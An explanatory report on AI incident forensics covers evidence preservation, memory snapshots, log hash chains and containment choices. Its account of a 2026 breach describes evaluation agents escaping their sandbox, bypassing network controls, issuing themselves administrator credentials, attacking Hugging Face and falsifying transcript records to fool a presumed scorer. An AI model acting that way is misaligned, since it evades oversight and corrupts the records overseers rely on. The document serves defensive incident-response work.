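# Preserving and Examining Evidence After an AI System Incident

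## What the evidence is and how inspection can change it

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has caused harm or acted outside the limits its operators set. (The term also has an older meaning, the use of AI tools in ordinary digital forensics.) The investigator tries to establish what the system did, why, and who or what was responsible, carefully enough that the findings hold up if challenged in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. The evidence includes the model, the software that runs it, the input text and the resulting records. How long it lasts varies from years to less than the time between two requests.

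Engineers who see a service misbehave tend to restart it, restore the previous version, or send it a few test questions. These reactions are sensible and often stop the harm, but any of them can remove evidence that would have explained the failure. The conflict between restoring a service and preserving evidence predates AI. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) called returning a computer to a known state the "easy option" and observed that engineers had made great progress on tools for doing that but very little on tools for archiving evidence. Their guide for system administrators, usually cited as RFC 3227, is still a standard reference on what to collect first.

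The developer, the victim and outside investigators have all published accounts of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit software flaws. Agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 workers behind the dataset service, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and announced its models' involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem later that month (Fortune,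 2026). In August, two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 in the attack, and found that some had altered their own transcripts, the saved records of their runs.

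### What a running model consists of

Training produces the weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model itself, and the developer saves them in files called checkpoints. In ordinary use, the weights don't change from one reply to the next. An investigator who has them can test whether the tendency to misbehave was in the model at all. If the investigator also has the training data, they can look for the source of that tendency.

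A serving program loads the model's weights into accelerator memory, the memory of the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. The model computes a probability for every candidate next word, and the serving program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Accelerator memory also holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so the chips don't have to recompute them. Other software assigns requests to machines. The serving state is the memory, caches, queued requests, settings and routing at a given moment. An investigator can use it to learn whether the hardware and software ran the model properly during the incident.

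The cause of an incident is not always in the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poor answers from its Claude models to faults in the serving infrastructure. One fault occasually put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Another sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A perfect copy of the weights would have revealed neither fault. Anthropic also runs Claude on three makes of chip, so the model's name alone is not enough to identify the hardware and settings that produced a reply.

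The context window is the full text the model works from at one step. It consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, and documents fetched from a retrieval store, a searchable collection the operator maintains. Investigators can examine it to see what text the model had when it acted, and whether the problem came from outside, such as from an instruction someone planted in a document.

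Agents leave more evidence because they call tools (a browser, a command line, a payment function), and some write notes to a memory that carries over into later sessions. They normally work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which they are meant to stay. Investigators can compare tool records with the agent's own account of what it did, and files in the sandbox can show how it did it. Logs and transcripts show the order of events if the operator recorded it. In its advice on AI incident response, Microsoft warns that strong privacy defaults such as minimal logging and short retention also "narrow the forensic record", and advises companies to settle that trade-off before an incident.

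### Rules inherited from digital forensics

Investigators of hacked computers worked out the basic rules decades ago. Brezinski and Killalea tell administrators to collect evidence first and analyse it later. They recommend making a bit-level copy of the storage, then making a second copy from the first, called a working copy, and analysing only that one, because merely opening files can change their recorded access times. A cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any bit of a file changes, lets anyone check later that a copy still matches. The chain of custody records who found each item, who held it, and when and how it changed hands. Investigators keep changes to a minimum and write down every step with its time, because they may have to testify about it years later. An unavoidable change does less damage to a case when the notes show exactly what it was.

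The vocabulary comes largely from the international standard ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). In it, acquisition means copying a defined set of data. Spoliation means making or allowing a change that lowers the value of potential evidence, and tampering means doing so on purpose. An engineer who restarts a server in good faith can therefore commit spoliation. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86), published in 2006 by the US standards institute NIST, is most useful on preparation. It advises organisations to keep hashes of common files and records of normal configurations, send logs to a secure central server, set retention periods that allow for a later review, and be ready to show that nobody has altered the logs.

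All of this also applies to checkpoints and saved logs, which are ordinary files, but it fits a live AI service less well. The ISO/IEC standard lists devices such as hard drives, floppy disks, mobile phones, navigation systems and cameras, and it does not cover the analysis of evidence. NIST's *Incident Response Life Cycle Resources* (2024), a selection of further guides last updated in November 2025, includes guides on cloud computing and operational technology but none on AI systems.

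Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that the older guides remain sound but need extending. One difficulty is that the behaviour may not repeat. ISO/IEC calls a process repeatable if it gives the same results in the same environment, and a test on a language model can fail that standard even if no one makes a mistake. Operators also add, remove and re-index documents in retrieval stores all the time, so a copy made on Friday may lack the document that misled the model on Monday. Providers update models without announcing it, so an outside investigator who tests the service a week after the incident may be testing a different model under the same name, and usually cannot find out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field needs but still lacks "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour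 and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it.

### How inspection alters the evidence

A served model has no separate mode for being examined. Unless the investigators have set up a copy, a test question is one more request, and the system handles it like any other. The commonest ways of disturbing the evidence are these:

- A new request evicts cache entries. Accelerator memory is limited, and serving programs discard old KV cache entries to make room. An engineer who sends ten prompts to see whether the fault persists may push out what was left of the conversation that went wrong.
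- A restart clears memory, both on the accelerator and on the host machine. Rebuilding a machine does the same and usually wipes its disk too. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt its compromised nodes after the July breach, which it could hardly avoid doing. Anything in their memory that nobody had copied by then was gone.
- A test conversation writes to agent memory. Suppose an investigator asks a travel assistant why it cancelled a customer's flight. The assistant may save a note of the exchange, and someone who reads that memory a month later has to work out which notes came from the customer and which from the inquiry.
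- A sandbox reset removes recent history. OpenAI's research system gave each run its own container, a small self-contained computing environment. When an operator resets or discards an environment of that kind, the command history, temporary files and half-written scripts inside it disappear unless someone has exported them.
- Log rotation deletes old entries on a schedule. If a service keeps thirty days of logs and the first complaint arrives on day twenty-eight, three days of discussion about who should investigate are enough to lose the beginning of the story.
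- A rollback replaces the deployed version. One of the faults in Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway, as a precaution. Its users gained by that. Anyone who still wanted to know whether Sonnet 4 had been affected would first have had to recreate the earlier deployment.

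The same compiler bug shows that inspection can change the behaviour as well as the record. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Even reopening an old session can change the evidence. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of a change it made on 26 March 2026 to Claude Code, its coding agent. When a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the software cleared the model's older reasoning to make the restart faster. A bug then made it repeat the clearing at every turn. An investigator who resumed such a session to ask the model what it had been thinking would have triggered the removal of that reasoning.

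The usual rule of copying evidence before examining it applies more strictly to AI systems, because querying a system can itself alter the evidence. If investigators must query the live system, they can at least record the time, the account and the exact text of every request, so that others can later separate the investigators' traces from those of the incident.

### What an investigator can reach

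How much evidence investigators can copy depends on who they are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (August 2026) sort investigations by three levels of access. A developer examining its own model has white-box access, which covers the weights, training data and training records. A business that runs somebody else's model usually has grey-box access, which covers only the deployment's logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool records and configuration. A regulator or outside response team often starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and timing, and has to ask for the rest.

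Their example is a regulated financial advisory firm that deploys another company's assistant, which can search a retrieval store, read customers' histories and carry out transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is extra training for a particular use), a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, hidden instructions in text the assistant read, a model update, or weak controls on the transaction tool. The firm, the model's provider and a regulator each investigate.

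| | Firm (grey box) | Provider (white box) | Regulator (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Serving logs, prompts, customer histories, retrieval store, tool and policy-check records | The deployed weights, fine-tuning data and training configuration, besides deployment evidence | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preserves | A frozen retrieval store; exported records with hashes and timestamps | Signed copies of the weights and fine-tuning data | Transcripts and reported version names; learns later that the model has since changed |
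| Finds | The retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour; the policy checks ran as configured | A link between the steering and poisoned fine-tuning examples | Systematic harmful behaviour in a stand-in model, with no way to tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs |
| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude from this that the provider holds the most durable evidence, which is often also the most informative about causes, while the party that first suffers the harm often cannot reach it. The short-lived evidence is also little help to that party unless someone turned on recording beforehand.

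The scheme deserves some caution. The example is invented, so its steady rise from low to high confidence is an assumption, not a finding. The provider's "high" confidence depends on tracing behaviour back to training data, a technique that the same paper describes as often approximate in large models and difficult for others to reproduce. The paper also acknowledges that real access is more uneven than three levels suggest. In 2025, Anthropic held all the available evidence, but its own privacy controls still limited when its engineers could look at the conversations that had gone wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and have not yet tested it on a body of real investigations.

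The few real cases available fit it reasonably well. When users complained about Claude Code in early 2026, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls, with no access to Anthropic's internal systems. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes Anthropic later identified, although Anthropic's post-mortem did not confirm every claim. The session files were enough to show that something had changed, but Anthropic supplied the causes. Similarly, as of 16 July, Hugging Face had reconstructed the timeline of an attack from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions but could not say which model had driven the attack.

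According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough independent inquiry needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, searches of the training data and interviews with staff. The three access levels don't cover interviews. Brezinski and Killalea's 2002 collection steps do allow for them, since they include noting who was present, what those people were doing, what they observed and how they reacted.

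## Stopping the system and capturing its running state

Responders can avoid much of the conflict between stopping the harm and saving the evidence by isolating the system before they shut it down. An agent that can't reach anything outside its sandbox does little further damage, and its memory stays in place while responders copy it.

### The first hour

The steps below are for a live AI service and follow the older rule of collecting evidence before analysing it. They assume the harm is not serious enough for a delay of seconds to matter.

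1. Name an evidence lead. This person keeps the incident log and decides what the team copies and in what order. Someone else should restore the service, because few people can do both jobs well in a hurry.
2. Record the time. Note the current time in UTC, what each affected machine's clock shows, and when and how the first alert arrived. Investigators will later have to match up logs from machines whose clocks disagree.
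3. Freeze automatic deletion and redeployment. Suspend log rotation, sandbox clean-up, scheduled releases and automatic restarts. Many services restart any program that stops answering health checks, so a team that pauses a program to copy its memory may otherwise lose that memory a minute later.
4. Isolate the system. Send new requests elsewhere, block outbound connections and revoke the credentials the system was using. Leave one route open for logs and for the investigators.
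5. Capture the running state, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Hash each copy as soon as it is complete.
6. Stop the system once someone has checked that the copies open. In some cases the law requires the operator to inform the authorities before altering the system any further.

A team without tools for copying memory shouldn't spend the hour looking for them. It can still save the sandbox files, the list of running processes and the recent logs, which are also easier to interpret than a copy of memory.

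### Choosing how to contain the harm

Responders have several ways of containing a system, and the fastest are not always the most destructive.

| Action | How quickly it protects | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | Seconds to minutes, if the block covers every route | Memory, processes and files on the machine | Open connections and replies in transit; remote logging too, if it uses the same route |
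| Revoke credentials | Minutes, though tokens already issued may work until they expire | Almost everything on the machine | Little, if someone first lists the accounts and their permissions |
| Divert traffic | Seconds to minutes for new users; no effect on runs in progress | Memory and files; old cache entries last longer without new requests | The chance to observe the fault in live use |
| Pause the process | Almost at once | Host memory, accelerator memory and files | Connections that time out; possibly the whole job, if the model runs on many chips |
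| Kill the process | Almost at once | Saved files and logs, unless clean-up removes the container too | Host memory, accelerator memory and unsaved work |
| Roll back | Minutes or longer | The faulty version's files, if the operator archives them | Memory, and the exact combination of model, software and settings |

Diverting traffic, cutting the network and revoking credentials work well together and leave memory intact, but capable agents can get around them. According to OpenAI, on 9 July 2026 one of its agents encountered the outbound network controls and then bypassed them through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages. Ten days later, agents found a signing key left over from earlier activity and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential, so deleting the old accounts would not have kept them out. Responders need to put the network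 block where the agents cannot reach it, and to replace both the credentials and the keys used to create them.

Pausing a process is usually better than killing it, because a paused process can't do anything and its memory is still there. Rolling back is better left until after the capture, because it replaces the deployment that investigators want to examine.

Losing evidence is justified when people or outside parties are still suffering serious harm and the responders have no equally fast way to stop it that preserves the memory. If a hospital's AI system is sending wrong doses to infusion pumps, nobody should spend five minutes on a memory image while that continues. But if an agent has already deleted a customer's files and is now idle, killing it protects nobody. Between these cases, the responders have to weigh a few more minutes of harm against the risk that an unexplained failure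 happens again. If forty agents are misbehaving in the same way, the team can kill thirty-nine and isolate one to preserve the evidence.

Whoever orders the system stopped should write down the time, the harm in progress, the alternatives they considered, and what they expect to lose. A few lines will do: "14:32 UTC. Duty engineer killed all 40 runs. Agents were still writing to a customer's database and the firewall change needed ten more minutes. No memory saved. Sandbox disks intact." An investigator can then tell whether missing evidence was given up deliberately or is unexplained.

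Limiting how long people may deliberate also helps. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on software that would terminate evaluations if nobody responds, but terminating a run clears memory that a pause could have kept as evidence.

### What disappears first

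Brezinski and Killalea's guide ranks evidence by how fast it disappears, from processor state down to archived media. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order of volatility for AI systems, in nine levels:

1. Accelerator memory: the KV cache, the intermediate values of the current calculation, and requests in progress. New work can overwrite it within a single request.
2. The assembled context window. It usually disappears with the request unless the serving software logs it.
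3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit. Investigators can recover these only if a recording was already running.
4. Host memory and the state of the software that coordinates the agents. Ordinary memory forensics can copy these.
5. Serving logs. They are easy to copy where they exist, but many operators don't keep them.
6. The retrieval store and its index, which a copy shows at one moment only.
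7. Agent traces and agent memory, where the coordinating software records them.
8. Checkpoints. They are stable, but only the party that holds them can copy them.
9. Training data and the record of how the developer produced the model. These last longest and often reveal the most about poisoning, but usually stay with the original developer.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this problem the "volatility reachability inversion": operators rarely record the evidence that decays fastest, and the injured party has no access to the evidence that lasts. In practice, a business that uses another company's model can collect only the middle of the list: logs, retrieval store and agent traces. It should copy these in the first hour and, at the same time, ask the provider in writing to preserve the rest, giving the times and request numbers of the affected conversations.

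Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to collect the most volatile *reachable* evidence first, even if a more durable item would reveal more. This is a sensible default, but the order of collection needs adapting to each deployment. For example, it has no separate level for the sandbox's own disk, which belongs near the top in a system that discards each container at the end of a run. They describe recovering accelerator memory as "largely aspirational" with current tools unless the operator prepared for it, so a team that hasn't prepared should start lower in the order.

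### Copying memory and running programs

A host memory image is a copy of everything in a machine's main memory, including the serving program, the agent software and any text they are handling. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) made the images for *AI Psychiatry* with LiME, a tool for Linux machines. LiME runs inside the operating system, so loading it overwrites a little memory, and the rest keeps changing during the copying. The image also takes skill to read, because few tools can find AI software's data structures in it.

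A process snapshot covers less, but investigators can resume it. The Linux tool CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) freezes a program, writes its memory and other state to disk, and can later restart it from the same point. Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, uses CRIU for its "forensic container checkpointing" feature. This report uses "snapshot" because "checkpoint" normally means saved weights in AI. According to Kubernetes (2022), investigators can copy a container without alerting the software inside it, then restore the copy in a sandbox as many times as they like.

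Kubernetes' checkpoint feature has been in beta, and on by default, since version 1.30, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API*. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008* explains that usually only cluster administrators working on the machine itself can use it, and that it fails if the underlying container software doesn't support it. It copies one container at a time, but Kubernetes' *KEP-5823*, a design proposal, would extend it to a pod, a group of containers that run together, and would make restoring easier. A snapshot usually contains all the memory of every process in the container, which can include passwords, encryption keys and customers' conversations, so the evidence lead has to restrict access to it as soon as it is created.

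Pausing a virtual machine stops a whole simulated computer at once, including background programs that a snapshot of one container would miss. The operator can then save its memory and disk. Snapshots taken from a cloud provider's console often leave out the memory. Sysdig, a security company, points out that they copy only the "cold" state on disk. If the virtual machine has direct control of a GPU, saving the machine's memory usually leaves out the GPU's memory. The virtual machine's clock may also fall behind during the pause, and the incident log should record any such delay.

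GPU memory needs its own tool, because CRIU alone copies only what the main processor can see. NVIDIA provides a utility called cuda-checkpoint that works together with CRIU:

1. cuda-checkpoint blocks new calls to the GPU driver.
2. It waits for the GPU to finish the work already submitted.
3. It copies the GPU's memory into host memory and releases the GPU.
4. CRIU then saves the whole program to disk, including the copied GPU memory.

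Copying GPU memory into host memory changes the evidence. The GPU may compute a little more before the copy begins, and the copied data overwrites host memory that might have held traces of deleted files or finished conversations. The host also needs enough free memory to hold the copy, which could be up to 640 GB for a server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

The early version of cuda-checkpoint handled only one process at a time and did not support some kinds of shared memory. *CRIUgpu* (2025) later combined GPU and CPU state in one container snapshot. It worked on machines with one or several NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100 and A100, and on AMD hardware, and its code became part of CRIU 4.0. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes snapshots of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. These snapshots require driver version 580 or later (590 for several GPUs) and x86 processors, which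 rules out servers built around NVIDIA's own Arm chips. NVIDIA built this feature to start new servers quickly, so an investigator should check that a snapshot includes the cache from the incident.

Small hardware differences can still make these tools fail. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Running cuda-checkpoint on SGLang fails on H200, but succeeds on H100*, a user ran the same small model on these two closely related chips and could take a snapshot only on the H100. The user's driver, version 575, was older than NVIDIA now requires, so an update may have solved the problem. Another forum thread, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, concerns a hardware mode that hides memory even from the machine's owner. Snapshots failed in that mode, and a reply confirmed that it did not support them. An operator that relies on this mode for privacy therefore cannot collect this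 kind of evidence. Operators can only know what will work by testing it on their production hardware before an incident.

Large models are harder to freeze because they run on many chips that exchange results for every word. If responders freeze one chip, the others wait for it. After a set time, the communication software usually treats this as a failure and ends the job, and an automatic restart may then clear the memory on all the chips. Responders have to lengthen or switch off those timeouts first, then pause every part as close to simultaneously as they can. If the parts pause at different times, the copies of each chip's memory may be inconsistent with one another.

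The order of volatility would also put accelerator memory before host memory, but the reverse order can be safer, depending on the tools. Oygenblik and colleagues copied host memory first and GPU memory immediately afterwards, because their method of copying GPU memory stopped the program. On a busy server, new requests can overwrite the cache during the minutes it takes to copy host memory. Diverting traffic beforehand reduces this risk.

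### When the KV cache is worth keeping

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the model stores a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens refer back to. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of these lists), 128 numbers in each list and 2 bytes per number therefore needs:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

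The cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 33 GB, although the text would fit in roughly half a megabyte. A server with dozens of long conversations in progress may hold more than a terabyte of cache, and saving it all could delay both the repair and the rest of the capture.

Saving the model's key-value cache is usually unnecessary, because anyone who has saved the weights, text, software and settings can compute it again. The result may differ slightly in the last digits on other hardware, but this rarely matters. It makes more sense to save the exact tokens, in order, since they take up much less space than the cache.

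The cache is worth keeping when the text is incomplete or the calculation itself may have been faulty. If the operator logged only part of what the model received, the cache may be the only record of the rest. If a compiler bug or faulty chip corrupted the calculation, as in Anthropic's 2025 incident, repeating it on sound equipment would produce the right values and hide the fault. An investigator could find the fault by comparing the saved cache with the recomputed one. The same comparison could show that the server had mixed up two users' conversations or dropped part of a long one to save space. In such cases, saving the cache of one affected conversation is a reasonable compromise.

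### What researchers have recovered from memory

Oygenblik and colleagues presented *AI Psychiatry* at USENIX Security 2024 as the first system to recover a complete neural network from a combination of host and GPU memory. They designed it for models that keep learning after release, because such a model may not match any saved file when it fails. Their example is a self-driving car that misreads a road sign and crashes.

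The software, AiP, first finds the object in host memory that represents the model. It follows the links from that object to each layer, calculates how many numbers the layer should contain, and looks for them in host or GPU memory. It then rebuilds the model in a new program on the investigator's computer. The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, using five designs in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common AI frameworks. AiP recovered every weight, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours.

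They also showed that a memory copy can make it easier to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer. They planted backdoors in 24 versions of two road-sign models. A test of the weights recovered from memory found the backdoor every time, with four false alarms, and took about an hour and a half per model. A test that could only send the model questions took about two days and found none. In another experiment, they copied memory every five minutes while a model was learning. The backdoor appeared in the first copy after they introduced poisoned data, so a series of copies can help date a change as well as reveal it.

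The largest of these models had about 95 million weights, and each ran on one computer with a single consumer GPU. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 740 times larger and normally needs several GPUs. Its weights normally don't change during use, so investigators can also get them from saved files. AiP's approach would be more useful if the system learned during use, if the files were missing, or if someone might have altered the weights in memory.

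In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues studied language models that run entirely on a phone. A suspect can delete a conversation with such a model and leave no log on the phone or any server. The researchers deleted a conversation in one app and found its KV cache still intact in memory, because the app had removed only its reference to the cache.

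The ORISA system recovers both the tokens and the cache and loads them into a new session, so that an investigator can continue the conversation. Tests covered 10 Android apps with three small models and two context lengths, 60 sessions in all, on one type of phone. ORISA recovered everything within the context window. It also recovered an average of 38% of the tokens and 33% of the cached values from beyond the window, where the model could no longer use the text. These figures come from the detailed results, and those in the abstract differ slightly. Because of this extra data, the model could recall an average of 46 invented project notes in the restored sessions, although only 27 had still been within the original window.

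Questioning a restored session is less reliable than reading the recovered text. In a separate test with 450 questions, original and restored sessions produced the same numbers of right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that investigators can treat a restored session's answers as credible evidence of what the original model would have said. But in 26 of the 150 cases where the model had not been given the information, it made up an answer, both before and after restoration. Such an answer would be poor evidence of what the suspect typed. Xu and colleagues also warn that further questions can influence the session, and recommend returning to the recovered state when necessary.

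Old conversations are also much easier to find on a phone than in a data centre. The researchers had full control of the phone, and the app was still running. For one of their models, the cache for a 256-token window took up less than 9 MB. A commercial server handles many people at once, constantly reuses memory and spreads each model over several chips. Deleted text may survive there for a much shorter time, and a copy of the server's memory will include conversations of people unconnected to the incident.

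### How OpenAI contained its agents

Several times in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to choose between stopping a system, watching it and preserving its state. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan for open network services inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced the scan to agents in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face breach. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. By 29 June they were running their own commands on it, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it.

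Letting a run continue can produce useful evidence, but only if someone is recording it. In its account of that decision, OpenAI does not mention making any copies.

On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and software that the agents had installed. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage (the first preservation step in its account) and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early the next morning, so preserving the storage did not delay the repair for long. OpenAI does not say whether it also saved the old server's memory. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) summarises the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference and writes that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI kept a copy of the storage and cleared the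 messages from the live server.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand what the agents' messages meant. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June. An evidence lead who kept a running log might have connected the two incidents.

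The next major alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's timeline also records that pods and storage volumes the agents had created were deleted at 17:11, but it does not say who deleted them. Anyone using the timeline as evidence would need to know, because the deletion destroyed evidence of the agents' own activity if they did it themselves, but was part of the containment if a responder did it.

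In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods created by the models, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Terminating a pod clears its memory and often its temporary files, but a disabled repository can keep its contents. OpenAI also reimaged the compromised worker machines, replacing their disks' contents with a clean installation, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage.

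The only material OpenAI describes preserving at this stage is a set of files the agents had placed in an outside organisation's public storage. It used what it calls a "controlled process to preserve and remove" them. The same day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the saved files, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. This led OpenAI to connect the two incidents.

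OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied the pods' memory or the worker machines' disks before removing them. Its timeline includes events inside some of those machines, so some records survived, perhaps in central logs. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the affected family of models and reported that the models were shut down. On 29 July, however, it found and stopped one more version that was still receiving a little traffic. A complete list of running copies, available much earlier, would have helped OpenAI contain the models and decide what to save.

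OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. The tool should shorten delays like the one on 19 July, but it will also clear the agents' memory sooner unless OpenAI adds a step to capture it first. OpenAI also plans to settle who may decide to pause, isolate or restore a system after an incident, but the examples it lists don't include preserving evidence.

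## Securing logs and transcripts and testing whether they can be trusted

Logs and transcripts last longer than data in a computer's memory, so responders can usually copy them after capturing the running state. An investigator then has the harder task of finding out whether any records are missing, whether anyone has changed them since they were written, and whether they were accurate to begin with. In the Hugging Face case, some records were missing and some were false.

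### What to export for each run

The natural unit to export is a run, meaning everything one agent did from start to finish. A complete export contains these records:

| Record | What it should contain | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered prompt and raw reply | The exact text the model received and produced at each step, after the software filled in its templates | The operator's instructions and other text that the user never saw |
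| Model and settings identifiers | Exact model version, serving software, and settings such as how randomly the software picks words | Any way of knowing which version to run again |
| Retrieved text | The passages themselves, as well as the documents' names | The original wording, if someone has since edited the document |
| Tool calls and results | Full commands, raw results and error messages | Any check on the agent's own summary of its work |
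| Reasoning text | The working a model writes before it acts, where the operator keeps it | The best evidence of motive |
| Per-action timestamps | A UTC time for every step, from a clock outside the sandbox | The order of events across several agents or machines |
| Sandbox events | Programs started, files changed, crashes and resets | The difference between a quiet period and a gap in the record |
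| Network records | Destinations, times and amounts of data, logged outside the sandbox | An independent account of what the agent contacted |

Many operators keep only some of these records. The evidence lead should list the ones the team couldn't get, because a later reader may otherwise take a missing record as a sign that nothing happened. Raw log files are better evidence than screenshots or pages from a monitoring dashboard, which often shorten long entries. Whoever exports the logs should note the exact search, the period it covered and the number of records it returned, so that someone else can repeat the search and compare the number of records.

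The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, gives similar advice for security teams in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). OASIS Open announced the framework together with a companion guide on signing models in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

Most of the framework's twelve log fields match the table above, but some are useful additions. One identifies the person or machine account behind each action. Another is a session number that links entries from different services, so investigators don't have to match them by time alone. The framework also recommends logging the number of tokens in each input and output, mainly to detect abuse. Investigators can also use these counts to spot missing text, such as when the log records 9,000 tokens for a prompt but the saved text contains only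 6,000.

CoSAI also calls it essential to keep the raw reply, because a model may not give the same answer twice. It recommends keeping the logs of connected components such as web servers and databases, and tracking whether users' inputs have gone into later training data. Otherwise, an attacker's text could end up in the next version of the model without anyone noticing.

The twelve fields don't include reasoning text or sandbox events, which matter a great deal for agents. For containment of assistants with a memory, CoSAI suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would destroy evidence. In the same table, it tells teams to make forensic copies before containment, so even an engineer in a hurry needs to read both entries.

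### Protecting the copies

Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a date its owner has set. Cloud providers offer it as an ordinary setting, but some versions let certain administrators lift the lock early. The evidence lead should check who has that power. The copies also need to be kept in an account separate from the system under investigation, because agents at OpenAI have obtained administrator credentials for the server that held their messages.

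For a finished file, a single hash is enough to reveal later changes. A log that is still growing needs a hash chain, in which each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a starting value that everyone knows. This example has three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| i | Entry | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
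| 1 | 14:01:07 Agent opens customer database | H(0000, entry 1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01:22 Agent deletes 300 records | H(7c1e, entry 2) = 03fa |
| 3 | 14:01:40 Agent reports task complete | H(03fa, entry 3) = b96d |

Suppose someone later changes "deletes" to "reads" in entry 2, and its hash becomes, say, 51d8. Entry 3's text is unchanged, but its hash depends on entry 2's, so it becomes H(51d8, entry 3) = e240. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the hashes stop matching the recorded ones at entry 2.

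A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards. They can also delete entry 3, and the two remaining entries will still match. The operator can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider, such as another company or a timestamping service. If the outsider holds the hash b96d and the entry count 3, a forger would need to build a different three-entry chain that ends in the same hash, which is practically impossible with a modern hash function.

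### Records that were false from the start

A hash chain reveals changes made to a log entry after the software recorded it, but it does not show whether the entry was accurate when recorded.

METR found falsified tool records in at least 96 of about 1,300 OpenAI transcripts, or roughly 7%. The recorded command or result did not match what had happened. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would have sealed both lines without revealing the mismatch.

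The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their hacking tasks in the permitted way, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about half under looser definitions. In the cases METR saw, the agents never gave deceiving humans as their reason for tampering.

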